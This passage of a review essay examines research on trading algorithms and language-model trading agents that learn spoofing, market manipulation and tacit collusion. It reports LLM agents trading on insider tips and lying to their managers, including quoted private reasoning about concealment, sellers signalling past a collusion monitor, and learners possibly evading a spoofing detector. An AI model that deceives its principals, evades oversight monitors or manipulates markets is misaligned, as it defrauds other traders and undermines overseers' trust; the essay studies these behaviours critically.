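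An algorithm trained inside this model would learn to spoof either way, just as one trained in a faulty simulator would learn to buy and resell. Whether it kept spoofing in a live market would depend on how other traders respond. They must respond to some extent, because Coscia's programs made money. Fabre and Challet (2025) work on measuring this response in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*. They trained a neural network on cryptocurrency exchange data to predict price movements from the size and position of new limit orders.

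The assumption that at most one unit of a large order can trade also favours spoofing, because the market maker risks only one extra unit of inventory.

### Are the actions innocuous?

Cartea and colleagues write that the market maker gives its algorithm only "an innocuous set of actions", and that spoofing arises from the order in which the algorithm uses them. They contrast this with Cartea's earlier model, which included spoof orders from the start.

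I think the claim is only half right. Two of the seven actions are large orders that disappear one step later. A real trader may place a large order to buy a lot of shares, but in the model a large order can never buy more than a small one. The only reason to choose it is its effect on the order book. Under the test of origin, the large order is almost a part useful only for the violation.

Cartea and colleagues probably made this choice for convenience. They say they built cancellation into the action so that the model would not have to keep track of orders left in the book. Real market-making programs also replace their quotes constantly and can often choose the size of each quote. An engineer could easily give a learning agent the same options without thinking of spoofing.

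The paper therefore shows that an optimizer with a suitable tool may use it to mislead others without being told to, but not that an optimizer would invent the tool. A harder test would let the agent place orders of any size, expose each order to trading in full, and make cancellation a separate decision. If placing and then canceling large orders were still profitable, the description "innocuous" would fit much better.

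### Two market makers

Cartea and colleagues also simulated two market makers in the same stock, since competition might remove the profit from spoofing. The first had an $\alpha$ ten times as high as the second's, so it was more averse to holding inventory. In one version, each trained in a model without the other before they traded in the same market. In another, they kept learning together by Q-learning, which updates an estimate of each action's value after every step.

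The published table seems to have a mistake in its baseline, which gives the results for each market maker alone. As printed, the first market maker's result when it starts with four units depends on how much the second one holds, although the second is absent. The figures make sense if the first three are for the first market maker's three starting positions and the next three are for the second's. The table below follows that order and gives the average number of spoofing sequences in 50 half-second steps for Amazon, with both market makers starting from the same inventory.

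| Market maker | Starting inventory | Alone | Trained separately, then together | Learning together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 27.0 | 30.7 | 21.3 |
| Second | 0 | 32.4 | 32.8 | 32.1 |
| First | 4 | 14.5 | 16.2 | 1.2 |
| Second | 4 | 17.4 | 18.3 | 15.2 |

The numbers are high because a large order can end one sequence and start the next. On this reading, separately trained market makers spoof slightly more together than alone. Cartea and colleagues conclude from the figures' printed order that such market makers sometimes interfere with each other when they start with the same inventory, but that finding appears to come from the figures being misplaced.

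Cartea and colleagues' more interesting finding, which still holds, is that when two market makers learn together, each starting with four units of inventory, the first almost stops spoofing while the second continues nearly as before. The second's large orders tilt the order book, which helps everyone who wants to sell, so the first can benefit without placing such orders itself. Neither communicates with the other or knows the other's inventory. The researchers call this coordination, though "free-riding" might describe it better.

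A second trader therefore doesn't eliminate spoofing in this model. But the simulation leaves out competition for a place in the queue, which could matter a good deal. Both market makers can sell at the same price without either waiting behind the other. In a real order book, a trader who tilts the market may find somebody else's sell order first in line.

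## Do learning traders discover manipulation or collusion in experiments?

In Cartea and colleagues' main results, the market maker did not have to learn its strategy, and its large orders disappeared automatically. An older experiment comes closer to a realistic test because its agent placed ordinary bids that other traders could accept, and it had to learn when to cancel them. The agent was spoofing after ten simulated days of training.

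### Byrd's simulated stock market

Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, used a simulator in which about a thousand programs trade one stock. Five hundred bid and offer at random around a private valuation. Another 500 buy or sell when the market price differs from their own valuation. Ten high-frequency traders predict short-term price moves from the order book, so a false order can mislead them. The experimental agent's messages reach the exchange in 33 nanoseconds, far faster than those of the high-frequency traders, which take 21 to 399 microseconds.

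Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand. It buys stock, places false bids slightly below the best bid, and waits for other traders to raise the price. Then it sells the stock and cancels the bids. The program made money across the settings Byrd tried, although it earned less with smaller false bids because the order-book traders reacted less to them.

Byrd used data from these runs to train a detector, a neural network that takes a trader's last twenty order actions and returns a score between 0 and 1. The data contained 2.6 million sequences, about 3% of them from the spoofing program, and some were held back from training. On those, the final version missed one of about 17,000 spoofing sequences and wrongly flagged 36 of about 505,000 others.

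The task was easier than it appears from those figures. The detector ignores price and size, and uses only whether the trader placed or cancelled an order and whether it was an order to buy or to sell. Another version, which had only the sequence of placements and cancellations, missed just 18 spoofing sequences. So in this market, that sequence is almost enough to identify a spoofer. It would be a much poorer clue in a real order book, where honest market makers cancel most of their orders.

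### An agent that learned to spoof

Byrd then replaced the handwritten program with a Q-learning agent. The agent's information consists of a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it holds stock, whether it has open orders, and whether it could now sell at its target profit. It can take six actions:

- buy immediately;
- bid slightly below the market price;
- sell everything it holds;
- cancel its open orders;
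- move an open bid to follow the market;
- do nothing.

Its reward is the profit or loss on each completed trade, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange. Neither part refers to spoofing.

A restricted version of the agent could only buy immediately, sell or do nothing, so it had no way to spoof. It still learned to trade profitably, making $405 a day on average and losing money on only 5% of days.

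With all six actions, the agent made between $23,644 and $120,997 a day, depending on the size Byrd set for its bids below the market. At 2,500 shares, the size Byrd used in later comparisons, it made $61,764. Its detector score averaged 0.755 across all sizes.

| Agent | Average daily profit | Average detector score | Average daily loss of the nine slower order-book traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest policy | $517 | 0.000 | $1,654 each |
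| Fixed spoofing policy | $48,627 | 0.842 | $158,853 each |
| Restricted learner | $405 | 0.000 | $1,776 each |
| Unconstrained learner | $61,764 | 0.755 | $756,587 each |
| Learner guided by action reranking | $21,871 | 0.043 | $83,964 each |
| Learner guided by reward shaping | $19,987 | 0.072 | $86,130 each |

In the market with the unconstrained learner, the ten order-book traders together lost about $7 million a day, and the learner kept less than 1% of that. The rest went to the thousand ordinary traders, whom the order-book traders had previously exploited. A firm running such a learner could not tell from its own profit how large the disturbance was.

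This violation is emergent, since nobody wrote a spoofing routine for the learner and it kept spoofing because this raised its reward. Byrd chose the size of the bids and had checked beforehand that a spoofing program could profit with these actions. But honest traders also bid below the market, move their bids and cancel them, so none of the six actions is useful only for a violation. In that respect, the experiment is stronger evidence than Cartea and colleagues' model.

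### Training the agent not to spoof

Byrd next used the detector to guide the learner away from spoofing, in two separate experiments. In reward shaping, the reward for a profitable trade shrinks as the detector's score $\Theta$ rises:

$$r' = r\,(1-\Theta).$$

If the agent makes $1,000 while its score is 0.8, its reward is 200. A strategy that makes $600 with a score of zero now earns a higher reward, so training should favour it.

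Action reranking leaves the reward alone and changes how the agent picks its next action. The agent normally picks at random, but with a higher probability for actions that have a higher estimated value $Q$. Before each choice, Byrd's program adds every possible action in turn to the agent's last nineteen and runs the detector on the result. It then uses the scores to scale down the estimated values:

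$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q_{sa}(1-\Theta_a)}}{\sum_j e^{Q_{sj}(1-\Theta_j)}}.$$

Suppose that the choice is between placing a bid, with an estimated value of 3, and doing nothing, with a value of 1. Without guidance, the agent bids 88% of the time. If the bid would bring the detector's score to 0.9, its value drops to 0.3, and the agent bids only 33% of the time. (The formula has a quirk. It moves negative values closer to zero, so an unprofitable action becomes more likely if it looks like spoofing. This matters little as long as spoofing is profitable.)

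Both methods brought the average score below 0.1, and both guided agents still made about forty times as much as the honest policy. Byrd concludes that the agents avoided spoofing, but acknowledges that this depends on defining spoofing as a high detector score, and that the guidance can only inhibit behaviour the detector recognizes.

Some results do point to a real change. The unconstrained learner occasionally had enormous losses, probably when someone traded against its false bids, while the guided agents had no such losses. The order-book traders' losses also fell by almost 90%.

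But those traders still lost nearly fifty times as much as they had to the restricted learner. Honest trading had never cost them nearly that much. The residual detector score doesn't account for the profit either. The reranked agent's score was about one-eighteenth of the unconstrained learner's. If its profit had fallen in proportion, it would have made about $3,500 a day, but it made almost $22,000. This is only a rough check, because profit need not be proportional to the score.

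The guided agents probably spoofed less than before but still profited from misleading bids in sequences that the detector did not recognize. They may instead have found an honest strategy that the restricted learner could not use, such as buying patiently below the market, but that would not easily explain why the order-book traders lost so much, unless the agents' bids were still influencing them. Byrd could check where the profit came from by hiding the agents' bids from the order-book traders. If the profit then fell to a few hundred dollars, it had come from misleading them.

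The guidance turned part of an unstated rule into a stated one, but the stated rule was to keep the detector's score low, which a learner can do by trading honestly or by finding a gap in the detector. Byrd's agent was poorly equipped to find gaps, because its yes-or-no facts did not include its recent orders or its score. A learner with a longer memory would have more room to disguise its trading, though the disguise may make any manipulation less effective. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that Wang and Wellman found in 2020 that spoofing could adapt to evade successively better detectors, but that it misled the market less as a result.

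### When the designers supply the action or the motive

Some experiments give the learner more help by including manipulation among its available actions. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models a trader moving around a small grid of portfolios towards a target, where a blocked square represents a contract that is hard to trade. The trader can choose from four honest actions, four manipulative ones, or doing nothing, and a manipulative action can move the obstacle out of the way. The model can show when spoofing is profitable and which costs would discourage it, but not whether a learner would invent spoofing, because the designers supplied it as an action.

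In Mizuta's 2020 experiment, the algorithm had more to discover for itself. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) describes how a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects strategies, traded in an artificial market with trend followers. The algorithm discovered that it could buy to start a price rise, let the trend followers continue it, and then sell.

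In other experiments, the designers give a trader an incentive to manipulate the market but don't tell it how. Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, simulated a market whose trades determine a benchmark price, and gave one trader an additional payoff that depended on the benchmark. They tested both simple manipulation strategies and strategies learned through deep reinforcement learning. The manipulator did worse in the market itself but more than made up for it with gains from the benchmark. Investors with the opposite exposure to the benchmark would bear the cost.

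This is the earlier example of a contract that pays the benchmark price, except that here a learner finds the profitable trades by itself. A firm has good reason to want its programs to maximize company-wide profit, so counting the outside payoff is not an instruction to manipulate.

Tsaknaki and colleagues tested whether a learner could find one of the profitable round trips Huberman and Stanzl described. In their simulated market, many small trades move the price much further than one large trade. The agent trades 21 times per episode and must finish with no holdings. After 500 practice episodes, it bought for twenty steps and sold everything in the last step. In quiet markets this made a statistically significant profit, about a fifth of the profit from the best strategy the researchers could find with full knowledge of the market. A rival method that had the correct formula for price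 effects, but had to estimate its parameters from 500 simulated orders, lost money.

I would be cautious about calling this a discovery.

The reward credits the agent with the price of whatever it buys, although a real purchase costs that money. Tsaknaki and colleagues note that when they reversed the sign, the agent sold first and bought everything back at the end. Either pattern is profitable in this market, but the steady trading in one direction seems to come from the reward, and the simulation's rules force the final trade. At the highest of the three volatility levels, which the researchers had estimated from Microsoft's actual share price, the agent's profit was indistinguishable from luck. Even the best strategy made no significant profit at that level.

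### Why two traders would hold back

Collusion requires at least two learners. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated speculators who trade a new asset each period and know what it will be worth at the period's end. The market has three other kinds of participant. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Another group of investors ignores news about the asset's value and buys more when the price is low. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total orders of the speculators and noise traders, but not who placed them.

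Suppose two speculators know an asset is worth €12 more than its usual price, and every 100 units they buy raise the price by €1. If each maximizes its own profit, both buy 400 units. The price rises by €8, and each makes €4 a unit, or €1,600. If they both buy only 300, the price rises by €6 and each makes €1,800. But either could then cheat by buying 450, which would earn it €2,025 and leave the other with €1,350. If they trade only once, both have a reason to buy more, so each ends up making €1,600.

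Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs that could not communicate. They measured collusion on a scale from 0, the competitive profit, to 1, the profit of a perfect cartel. With two learners and little noise, the average was about 0.75. This put profits only about 10% above the competitive level, because even a perfect cartel in the example would earn just 12.5% more than competing traders.

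### Punishment and shared mistakes

When there was little noise and many investors ignored the news, the learners sustained these profits by punishing aggressive trading. Each learner saw the previous period's price and asset value. Both traded cautiously if the price had moved only moderately for that value, but if it had moved too far, they traded aggressively for about two periods, which lowered everyone's profit.

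Early in training, aggressive trading looks profitable to each learner because the other is still acting at random. Once both trade aggressively, their profits fall, and so do their estimates of its value. By occasionally experimenting, they then find that caution earns more after a moderate price move. When both trade cautiously, the next price move is also moderate, so the pattern reinforces itself. After a large move, aggressive trading remains the better response, and this serves as the punishment.

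Dou and colleagues tested this explanation by adding an unexpected noise order to the trained learners' market. An order of about 0.25% of a learner's usual trade did not change what the learners did next. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off a similar burst of aggressive trading. When the researchers retrained the learners without the previous price, collusion dropped to zero. This is good evidence that the learners depended on the price to react to each other.

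When there is a lot of noise, a learner cannot reliably tell from the price what the other learner did. The same is true when few investors ignore the news, because the market maker then adjusts the price more closely to the information in the orders, and speculators have to trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know. In both cases, the learners could not sustain punishment, but they still earned more than traders who competed would have, because they made the same mistake.

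Suppose an aggressive trade is worth 110 on average and a cautious one 100. After a lucky run, a learner might estimate the aggressive trade at 140. It keeps making that trade, and further results bring the estimate back to 110. After an unlucky run, it might estimate the trade at 80. It then switches to cautious trades and rarely tests the aggressive one again, so the low estimate persists. More noise produces more unlucky runs. If both learners become too cautious, each benefits from the other's caution.

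Collusion was therefore strongest when noise was very low or very high, and weaker in between. Adding speculators reduced collusion under both mechanisms. Dou and colleagues call the punishment mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the shared mistake "artificial stupidity".

Better algorithms would probably affect the two kinds of collusion differently. A learner that corrected its mistake about aggressive trading would earn more, so a firm has an incentive to fix it. Dou and colleagues noted in an earlier version of their paper (2024) that the speculators profit in this way "provided they use equally naive algorithms". Collusion sustained by punishment is more durable, since the researchers found no small change of strategy that would benefit either learner. Giving the learners more information about past prices and orders strengthened this kind of collusion.

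The columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word collusion in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asking, "How can you have secret agreements without agreements?" His objection seems right to me for the shared mistake, because neither learner responds to what the other has done. But the punishment mechanism fits the usual meaning of tacit collusion, which does not require an agreement.

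### Planning against trend followers

The learners in that study react to past results. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2026), Dou presented follow-up work on programs that also anticipate how their current actions will affect later events. Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets* describes what happened when several such programs traded alongside investors who buy because prices have risen.

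Suppose good news raises an asset's value from €100 to €102. The programs buy together and push the price to €103. Trend followers see the rise and buy too, which pushes the price to €105. The programs sell to them during this second rise, and the price eventually falls back to €102. These figures are invented, but the simulated prices also overshot the asset's value before returning to it. The programs did not communicate. Neither the competitive benchmark nor the simpler learners produced this pattern.

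This resembles Mizuta's result, but with several programs instead of one. It also depends on the trend followers, because without them the programs would have much less incentive to push the price beyond the asset's value.

### Which results are emergent?

| Experiment | What the designers supplied | What the program found | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martínez-Miranda and colleagues | Manipulative actions and their effects | When to use them | Built in |
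| Mizuta | Trend followers | Buying to start a rise, then selling | Emergent |
| Shearer and Rauterberg | A payoff that depends on the benchmark | Trades that move the benchmark | Emergent, but with the motive supplied |
| Byrd, unconstrained learner | Ordinary actions and a large bid size | Spoofing | Emergent |
| Tsaknaki and colleagues | A reward that favours trading in one direction, and a forced final trade | How much to trade at each step | Partly built in |
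| Dou and colleagues, punishment | The previous price as information | Caution, and punishment after large price moves | Emergent, though not clearly a violation |
| Dou and colleagues, shared mistake | Noisy profits | Nothing that improves its own profit | A malfunction that happens to pay |
| Dou and colleagues, planning | Trend followers and an ability to plan | Coordinated buying and selling | Emergent |

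The shared mistake differs from the other cases because each of these learners would score higher if it traded more aggressively. They earn more than traders who compete with each other only because their rivals make the same mistake.

### How much do the simulations tell us about real markets?

Goldstein defends experiments of this kind on the grounds that human subjects may behave differently because they know they are in a laboratory, and algorithms have no such knowledge. But if the simulated market is unrealistic, an algorithm can still learn an unrealistic strategy.

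In Byrd's experiment, each of the nine slower order-book traders lost about three-quarters of a million dollars a day and kept relying on the order book. A real firm would have changed its program or stopped trading, probably within days, and the spoofing would have become less profitable. Dou and colleagues' market is harder to exploit in this respect, because the market maker keeps re-estimating its pricing rule from recent data. Dou and colleagues report that their results also hold when the market maker is a Q-learning program.

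However, their learners needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods of training. At one period per second of a normal US trading day, that would take from three years to more than 8,000. Dou and colleagues reply that firms train such programs in simulations before using them. This is reasonable for spoofing, where a firm needs only a fair imitation of the market. It is less convincing for punishment, which the learners developed by adapting to each other. Two firms that trained separately would each have to simulate a rival that behaved like the real one. Slow learning is also a much weaker objection to the spoofing result because Byrd's agent needed only ten simulated days.

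Dou and colleagues found collusion across a broad range of learning speeds and rates of experimentation, but its strength depends on the number of traders, the amount of noise and who else is in the market. Both mechanisms weaken as the number of informed traders grows, and real markets can have many more than two.

Liquidity, or how easily people can trade without moving the price, should also affect whether spoofing pays. Byrd's learner made $23,644 a day with bids of 750 shares and about four times as much with bids of 1,000. In a market with more genuine orders, a false bid of 1,000 shares would tilt the order book less and might earn no more than the 750-share bid did here. The spoofer could place a larger bid, but would risk a larger loss if somebody traded with it. In Cartea and colleagues' model, there is also less opportunity to spoof when the spread is narrow. A program may therefore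 be more likely to learn spoofing in thinly traded shares and small cryptocurrencies than in the most heavily traded stocks.

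## Do trading agents built on language models keep rules they already know?

The learning traders simulated by Byrd and by Dou and colleagues had no way to learn that any of their trading was forbidden, because nothing in their rewards or market data referred to the law. A language model, by contrast, is trained on statutes, judgments and years of news about insider trading. If the user's instructions leave out the ban on insider trading, it is still an unstated rule, but the model has already learned about it.

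An agent can know a trading rule without having that rule in its objective. Suppose a user tells the agent to make as much money as it can. The rule will affect the agent's orders only if the developer trained the model to act on such rules or something in the prompt leads it to do so.

A trading agent built on a language model may break a rule because it doesn't know the rule or doesn't recognize that it applies to a particular order. It may also knowingly break the rule to pursue its goal or because someone has put it under pressure. Telling the agent the rule should fix the lack of knowledge, and instructing it to check each order should help it recognize when the rule applies. Neither is sure to stop an agent that disregards rules under pressure.

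### An insider tip

In 2023 Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn published an early test, *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 manage investments in a simulation, put it under pressure, and then gave it an insider tip. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* that GPT-4 used the tip more often than not, and when it did, it usually gave its manager a false explanation. The firmest instruction against illegal trading made such trades very rare but did not eliminate them. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* that both the trading and the hiding became more common under factors such as market pressure.

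GPT-4 probably knew the trade was unlawful, since it would otherwise have had little reason to hide why it made the trade. Sarao's lies to exchanges counted against him for the same reason. But GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this finding may not apply to newer models.

Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran the scenario in *When Agents Collude* on seven open-weight models (which anyone can download) from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. All date from 2024 or early 2025, so they are also well behind the strongest current models. The agent manages a firm's portfolio. It has a public recommendation to hold a company's shares and a private tip that the company is about to merge. It decides whether to trade, reports its reasons to its manager, and then answers when asked directly whether it knew of the merger beforehand.

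In some runs a single agent did all this. In others, one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy, and a third made the trade and wrote the report. Each arrangement went through 14,000 runs, and another language model judged the results.

| Behaviour | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid the tip in the report, among runs with such a trade | 90.8% | 91.4% |
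| Kept hiding it when asked, among runs with a deceptive report | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three, among all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

In one run, Llama-3.1-70B wrote in its private reasoning that it needed a reply that would not reveal "that I acted on improper information". It then told the manager that its algorithms had found strong potential in market trends. At least in that run, the model recognized the problem by the time it answered.

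The researchers varied the agents' general instructions (from ethical to ruthless), the threat to the organization, the risk of getting caught, and how firmly the agent had refused beforehand. When the organization was under threat, single agents traded on the tip in 41.5% of runs and teams in 95.6%. Ethical instructions restrained single agents much more than teams. Under the same threat, about 9% of single agents with ethical instructions traded and kept up the deception to the end, compared with 80% of teams.

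How the team divides its work may explain part of this difference. The information agent's job includes passing on relevant private signals, so the trading agent receives the tip from a colleague, along with a recommendation based on it. It might therefore not recognize that the trade is illegal. But that would not explain why it denied knowing about the merger when the manager asked.

Onyame and colleagues then trained the models on general examples of honesty, such as disclosing a deceptive instruction or admitting an earlier lie. None of the examples involved insider trading. After this training, single agents traded on the tip in 24% of runs, down from 35%, and teams in 37%, down from 68%. In a further stage, a small model trained for honesty guided each model's choice of words as it wrote, which reduced persistent deception to 6% of runs for single agents and 15% for teams.

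The training did not teach securities law, so ignorance of the law is an unlikely explanation for the trades that the agents stopped making afterward. But the trained agents may just have become reluctant to trade. Testing them in a version of the scenario with a good lawful reason to buy would show whether they had.

These trades fit the definition of an emergent violation, since nobody asked for them and they served the agent's goal. But unlike Byrd's spoofing agent, these agents did not learn the behavior from repeated rewards. A language model can work out from a single tip that a trade will be profitable.

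### Rules written into the prompt

If the prompt states the rules, ignorance can't explain a violation. In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave current models $100,000 to trade in a simulated market for ten days, with three decisions a day. In the version based on mainland Chinese shares, an agent may not sell short, trade at a price more than 10% from the previous close, or sell shares on the day it bought them. A separate program checks every order and blocks those that break a rule.

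On average across sessions, 8.0% of orders from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke a market rule, compared with 11.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable and 11.8% for the Chinese model Kimi K3. Astra's rate is lower because it placed no orders in 42.5% of sessions, which Luo and colleagues counted as having no violations. If we exclude sessions without orders, the rates are about 14% for Astra, 13% for Claude Fable and 14% for Kimi.

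A particularly clear example of such a mistake comes from DeepSeek V4 Pro, an older model. After the share price rose from $102.30 to $118.10, the model wrote that this 15.4% rise was far beyond the 10% limit. It then submitted an order to sell 900 shares at $118.10 and claimed that the order complied with every rule.

This looks like a malfunction, in the sense used for trading programs, where the model failed to apply a rule it had just stated. The model is less likely to have disregarded the rule for profit, because a blocked order earns nothing.

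Some of the agents' mistakes were more excusable because the prompt left out certain facts, including how many shares the agent had bought that day. But when Luo and colleagues supplied the missing facts, the percentage of orders blocked for any reason changed little from the main experiment, going from 8.9% to 7.8% for Astra and from 11.5% to 12.3% for Claude Fable.

The instructions seemed to matter more. With an aggressive persona, 14.6% of Astra's orders failed the checking program's tests, compared with 3.2% under a conservative persona. The figures for Kimi were 28.8% and 9.0%. Part of the difference is arithmetic, because aggressive agents traded more and so fewer of their sessions automatically scored zero. All three models also had more orders blocked when told to maximize profit than when told to seek good returns within the rules.

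Luo and colleagues also asked models to judge another agent's orders. Of 128 orders that broke a rule or exceeded the agent's resources, Claude Fable wrongly approved 8. When it could also read the other agent's explanation, it approved 19. An explicit instruction to check the order reduced this to 2. Claude Fable could therefore apply the constraints, but a plausible explanation made it less likely to do so. Neither change had a clear effect on the other models.

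### A trader that writes posts

In the experiments above, the model that knows the rules also chooses the trade. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) uses separate models, connecting a reinforcement-learning trader to a language model that writes social media posts.

About every 30 seconds, the trader chose how many shares to buy or sell and picked a sentiment score from −1 to 1. A program turned the score into words such as "extremely negative" and prompted a small Llama model to write a post about the share in that tone. The trader's reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio since its last action.

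About once a minute, another trader read a sample of recent posts. It used a text classifier to label each one positive, neutral or negative, and bought or sold according to the overall sentiment. After the learner chose a very high sentiment for Apple, the Llama model wrote that the share was about to have a "MAJOR MOONSHOT".

Byrd ran the two traders against recorded Nasdaq orders for eight companies and an index fund, with and without the learner's posts. With the posts, the learner's average daily profit rose by 50%, from about $533 to $803, with gains in seven of the nine securities. The other trader's average loss grew by 14%. Byrd concludes that the learner had learned to move prices by choosing the mood of its posts. This resembles a pump and dump, in which someone talks up a share they own and then sells it.

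The figures leave some doubt about this. Byrd inferred the effect on prices from profits rather than measuring it separately. The learner gained about $270 a day, while the trader reading the posts lost only about $2.50 more, so almost all of the gain must have come from trades with the recorded orders, which could not react. Results also varied widely between runs. If we treat the runs as independent, the gain is only about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. A comparison of runs on the same share and day would be a sharper test, but Byrd does not report one.

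The design also made manipulation easy for the learner to find, because a post had no direct effect on the learner's portfolio and the sentiment setting could raise the reward only by influencing the other trader. The large orders in Cartea and colleagues' model had the same weakness.

If the effect is real, the violation is emergent, and ignorance explains it, though the two models lacked different information. The learner chose the sentiment without any information about the law or what its two numbers meant. The Llama model's training data may well have covered pump-and-dump schemes, but its prompt contained only recent orders and a sentiment, so it had no way to recognize that its client was trading on the posts. Edge's staff were in a similar position if, as Sarao testified, he had never told them his strategy.

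### Sellers who can send each other messages

Agrawal and colleagues studied price-fixing. Five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. The prompt told sellers to maximize their company's profit and did not mention collusion. Sellers could message each other once a round.

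The sellers, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, used the messages to discuss prices, and their asking prices rose above $90 and moved closer together. Human competitors who did this would be fixing prices. But the sellers did not profit from it. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, while total profit was $451 with messages and $613 without. Both differences could be due to chance.

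The researchers then added two kinds of pressure. In the oversight condition, they warned sellers in the prompt that any who colluded would lose their trading licence. Another model monitored the sellers' messages and, if it found clear collusion, limited all further messages to five characters. In the urgency condition, sellers received a message from the chief executive saying that a scoring system tracked the average price of their trades, and that they would be decommissioned if they did not keep healthy margins.

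| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Messages only | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and urgency | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, oversight and urgency | $96.16 | $450 |

The sellers probably knew that price-fixing is banned. One seller under oversight planned a message that would sound out the others without suggesting collusion or price-fixing. In the first condition, the sellers may not have recognized that competition law applied to an imaginary metal market, or they may have ignored the law. The fall in prices under oversight doesn't show which, because that condition stated the rule, threatened a penalty and later restricted messages, and any of these could have lowered prices. Some sellers kept signaling after the restriction, for example with a single arrow.

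The chief executive's message changed the sellers' objective as well as putting them under pressure, so the result may not show pressure overcoming a known rule. A seller scored on the average price of its trades should refuse low bids even if it never coordinates with anyone, and this may explain most of what happened. Sellers could have sold 150 lots in total, but with profits of about $16 a lot, the figures in the table imply that they sold fewer than 30. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that urgency alone might have made sellers reluctant to lower their prices.

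Language models also trade oddly when they cannot collude. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated a 1962 experiment in which human traders quickly found the competitive price. In the new version, 11 buyers and 11 sellers traded without sending messages, and the competitive price was $2.00. By the fifth round, the average price was $2.03 in markets of people, $2.24 in markets of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, and $1.82 in markets of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 agents.

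The GPT-5.4 agents often improved their offers one cent at a time and never reached a deal. Agrawal and colleagues had suggested that one-cent price cuts could be a covert signal between sellers. Struski and colleagues' results make both one-cent steps and high prices much weaker evidence of collusion.

### Does anyone punish a cheat?

A better test is to cut one seller's price and see how its rival responds. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market and forced one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one period. They then compared its rival's next price in the two markets. Suppose both firms charge $1.81 and one is forced down to $1.63. If the rival then charges $1.63 in the copy but $1.81 in the original, it has matched the whole cut. A firm interested only in its current profit would match less than half of it. A larger response can sustain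 a cartel if it makes undercutting unprofitable.

Of nine prompted pricing agents, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 responded to rivals' price cuts strongly enough to count as punishment. It matched the cuts in full but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. In a simulated asset market, no prompted agent punished rivals unless the prompt told it to.

Some agents charged high prices because they anchored on the numbers in their prompts. When Tran and Yu multiplied all the money amounts by ten, which should not affect a sensible strategy, six of seven results for open-weight pricing agents shifted relative to the competitive and monopoly prices. Such an agent may harm customers, but it is neither keeping nor breaking an agreement, so whether it knows the law hardly matters.

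Tran and Yu trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning against different scripted rivals, and its behavior became closer to that of a cartel. It learned to keep its price high against a rival that copied its last price, and to match the cuts of a rival that repeatedly undercut it.

When the researchers paired each trained model with a copy of itself, both pairs charged nearly the same high price and earned about one and a half times the competitive profit. But a firm could profitably undercut a model trained against the copying rival, because that model did not react. A model trained against the undercutting rival matched a 10% cut, which made the cut unprofitable in four of nine training runs. This model learned to enforce a cartel as a by-product of dealing with a rival that undercut it, although nobody had rewarded it for enforcement.

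The same test casts some doubt on Dou and colleagues' finding that Q-learning traders punish rivals when there is little noise. In Tran and Yu's low-noise market, Q-learning traders reacted to a rival's aggressive trade, but too weakly to make it unprofitable.

### Can we rely on what the agents write?

An agent's reasoning could help show whether it did not know a rule, disregarded it, or failed to recognize that it applied, but that reasoning can also mislead. Tran and Yu found that many pricing agents wrote about price wars or retaliation, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated, so an investigator who read only the text would have suspected too many agents.

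What a model writes can also make collusion easy to overlook. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) compared the text nine language models wrote while setting prices with the models' behavior. They checked whether the factors a model mentioned statistically predicted its prices, and whether its description of itself as competing or cooperating matched what it did. Neither measure reliably identified the collusive models. The most collusive model was open about cooperating but gave a poor account of what drove its prices. The model that described those factors most accurately also kept its prices above the competitive level.

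An agent's written reasoning is still useful when it is incriminating. Llama's plan to hide the insider tip is good evidence that it recognized a problem, just as Athena's emails are good evidence about its managers. Reasoning that mentions no wrongdoing is much weaker evidence of innocence. Lee and Park recommend examining the prices themselves and testing how an agent would respond to moves its competitors have not made.

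### How much comes from the prompt?

All these results come from simulated markets, and small changes in wording can alter them greatly. When Tran and Yu added a line with a reference price to the prompt, most of the trained models they tested opened at that price. In Agrawal and colleagues' auction, a short message from the chief executive raised the average price by almost $6.

The insider-trading experiments also present the agent with an unusually strong temptation. A valuable tip arrives just before the decision, and the public recommendation gives no reason to buy. The 35.4% rate for single agents is a share of runs in that situation, averaged over instructions and pressures the researchers chose, so it doesn't estimate how often a deployed agent would break the law. A model might also treat the scenario as fiction or as a test, which could make it more reckless or more careful than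 it would be with real money.

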